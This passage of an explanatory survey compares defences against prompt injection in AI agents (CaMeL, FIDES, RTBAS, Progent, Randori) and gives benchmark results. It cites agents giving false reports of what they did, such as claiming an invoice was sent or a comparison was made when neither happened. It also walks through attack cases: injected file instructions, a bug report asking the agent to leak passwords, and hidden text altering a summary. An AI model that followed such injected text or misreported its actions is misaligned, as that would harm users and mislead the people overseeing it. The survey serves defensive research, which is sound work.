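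The design guarantees that text the agent reads can't add steps to the program, and that a value can reach a tool only if the policy allows values with its tags. This guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the initial tags are correct, the policy matches what the user wants, and the interpreter tracks every value.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always tag values correctly. When a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds, CaMeL updates the variable's tag only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. They also found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once it was inserted into a fixed string.

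A third leak lies outside the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary Python code starts another attempt, and whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on secret data. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves demonstrated two other indirect leaks.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent, Randori. It runs on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that labels follow data everywhere. Its planning model can approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has read any. They compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each three times.

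| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without an attack, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 67% | 71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75% | 65% | 2 of 864 |

The 37.5% is far below CaMeL's published 77%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The rerun used different models and only 16 tasks, many of which require the agent to act on what it reads.

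The last column suggests that most of the protection here came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that would never appear in a program for the user's task. However, AgentDojo's standard attacks were not written with CaMeL in mind. An attacker who knew the design would try to change a value such as an address, and only the policy check can stop that.

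Two of the five successful attacks on CaMeL came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave the file's author the control that CaMeL is supposed to prevent. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a payment based on a file's contents. Label tracking can't distinguish a forged file from a genuine one, so it has to either allow payments based on both or block them all.

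### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

AgentDojo suits systems that plan before they read. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful instructions in the material the agent reads, such as a shop's page telling it to log in before paying. CaMeL's utility dropped severely on these tasks. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of them.

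According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL's version of Python also doesn't let the model define its own functions.

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the program has to allow for whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents. Its programs average 41 tool calls and 40 conditional branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

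CaMeL therefore suits an assistant that forwards one invoice much better than one that deals with whatever has come in that morning.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent choose its next step after each tool result, as ordinary agents do. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

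Anything derived from two pieces of data takes the stricter label of each kind. If their integrity labels are i₁ and i₂ and their lists of readers are R₁ and R₂, the result has the label

(untrusted if either i₁ or i₂ is untrusted, R₁ ∩ R₂).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes is labeled as readable only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't automatically send Marco a reply.

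FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call:

- The agent may take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- The agent may send data only to people who are all on its list of readers.

A developer can relax the first policy for part of a call. For example, the developer might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body.

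These rules would soon block much of an ordinary agent's work, because one untrusted email in its context makes everything it does afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing such text in a variable, outside the planning model's context. When the plan depends on something in the text, a quarantined model can read it and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no to whether an email proposes a meeting. Malicious text can make that answer wrong, but it can't pass a new instruction to the planning model through a yes or no.

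Willison describes a related design for collecting the month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant, and the agent sends the relevant files to the accounts department. Text in a malicious file could get that file included, but it couldn't change where the files go.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

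| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

By the researchers' count, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES with checks. The checks alone therefore stopped the attacks, and FIDES recovered some of the utility lost by adding them. Its task completion rate was on average about 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, and 16 points higher when both used o1, a stronger OpenAI model.

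The perfect security score is less impressive than it looks, because no attack in the test could arrive in a field that the software trusted. AgentDojo doesn't label fields as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The developer of a real email assistant doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and has to decide which senders, attachments and folders to trust.

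### Hiding what the agent doesn't need

In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University limit the spread of labels in another way. They observe that an agent's next step usually depends on only part of its history, so a screener picks out the relevant parts before each step. The software combines the labels of those parts and masks any part of the history whose label is stricter than the combined one. If the tool call would still break a policy, the user decides whether to allow it.

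FIDES hides untrusted text by default, whereas RTBAS shows the agent any text that a screener marks as relevant and then applies that text's label to the next call. The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the history affects the output. A screener mistake can ruin the task but shouldn't weaken security. If the screener misses an untrusted email, the software either masks the email or already treats the step as untrusted.

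On AgentDojo, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policies. Under attack, its utility was within about three points of an undefended agent's. Without an attack, its utility was 7 to 10 points lower than the undefended agent's, partly because the researchers treated every request for approval as a refusal. It did worst on the Slack tasks, completing 22% or 33% of them depending on the screener, because many require the agent to act on content from an untrusted website. On the banking tasks, it roughly doubled the running time and the cost.

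RTBAS did not track one possible injection because it was in text labelled as the user's own writing. The system depends on correct labels as much as FIDES does.

The main advantage of RTBAS is that it asks the user for confirmation less often. In 37 tests with private data, RTBAS with a language model as its screener asked unnecessarily 8.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% for a system that asks before every tool call.

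### Old principles and narrow tests

Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the agent-security company LaunchSafe, reviewed these systems in June 2026 and traced them to ideas from the 1970s. One is the reference monitor, a program that checks every attempt to use a resource. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. By this standard, CaMeL's leaks are routes that its monitor doesn't cover.

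Another is Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. In the version the review uses, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. An assistant that had opened a stranger's email could no longer pay a bill unless the user or another trusted source approved it. FIDES's rule for consequential actions has the same effect.

The review's main warning is that most of the impressive results come from fixed sets of attacks, such as AgentDojo's. Nasr and colleagues broke defences inside the model that had also done well on such sets. Code that checks labels is probably harder to attack than a classifier, because the attacker has to reach the goal through actions that the policy allows, but few researchers had tested this.

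Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test on Progent, the system of per-call rules, with a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Condition | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack designed for it | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The designed attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to get the model writing Progent's policy to allow it. It did worse than the standard attack, perhaps because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The result therefore shows little about how well Progent would resist a skilled attacker. Narisetty and colleagues left tests of CaMeL, stronger models and stronger attacks for later work.

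*The Devil is in the Context* (autumn 2026) found that a recent model resisted all the older attack cases the researchers selected, even without a defence, so they generated new ones.

| Defence | Attack success rate on new cases | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa, a classifier | 7.5% | 40% |

Without a defence, 17.5% of the new attacks succeeded. CaMeL was the most secure but completed less than a third as many tasks as PromptArmor. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there were probably about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor but completed 25 fewer tasks.

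*INFUSE* (2026) tested controls modelled on CaMeL and Progent with agents that run shell commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks for any of five models, and the Progent version cut utility by 64–75% for three of the four models with utility data. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. Shell agents are probably difficult to control this way because a single shell tool can read, change or send almost anything, so a policy has to interpret each command instead of just checking a recipient.

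*INFUSE* shows that a developer can copy CaMeL's general idea without getting the protection, but it doesn't show that the original design fails. Researchers are also extending the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), for example, applies it to groups of agents, where an injection stored in a database can pass from one agent to another.

### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains it using the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A stranger files a report that also tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then treats everything in the agent's context as private, so it blocks the public comment and can ask a person to review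 it. This works even if the stranger's text has completely fooled the model.

By default, if a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the software treats them as trusted and public. A developer who connected an inbox without labelling it would get no protection from the emails in it. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead.

GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support for labels. GitHub's tool server labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because an employee might paste a stranger's bug report into a private repository, where it would count as trusted.

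### Harm through permitted actions

These systems limit which actions untrusted text can cause, but text can mislead people without causing any forbidden action. In Gibney's experiment, hidden text in an email changed the amount in a summary. Willison's controller would have shown the user the same false summary, because it displays whatever the quarantined model returns, and that model would have read the hidden text. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to stop such attacks.

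Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem too. In one of their examples, the user asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. FIDES sends the summary because the user specified the recipient. A stricter policy could also require the contents to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't pass on anything a stranger had written, including a supplier's invoice.

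A loose policy creates similar problems. If CaMeL's policy allowed any address at the user's own company, the interpreter would correctly record that the address in October's phishing emails came from a stranger, but it would still send the invoice.

An action can also comply with a good policy and still be a mistake. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them. The agent saw a large amount, decided the transaction was suspicious without asking about its description, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had relied only on trusted data.

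When a policy blocks something the user wants, CaMeL and RTBAS ask the user to approve an exception, so they too depend on the user's attention. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. Labels can at least improve the request by showing, as Microsoft suggests, where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private data. A user might hesitate if the request said "this address came from the supplier's email and is not in your address book".

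FIDES protects the agent's final report even less. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as having no consequences, so FIDES doesn't check them against a policy by default. A developer could add such a check, but it would rely on labels that record where information came from, which don't show whether the information is true.

The software checks only the calls an agent makes, so it cannot detect when the office assistant reports a comparison with the purchase order that it never made. CaMeL's design could make one kind of false report easier to produce. The privileged model might end its program with a line that displays "The accountant has the invoice", written before the interpreter has sent anything. If the email tool were a stand-in that sends nothing, every tool call would pass its policy check and the user would still read a false report. The report would carry the label "trusted"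 because no stranger had written any of it.
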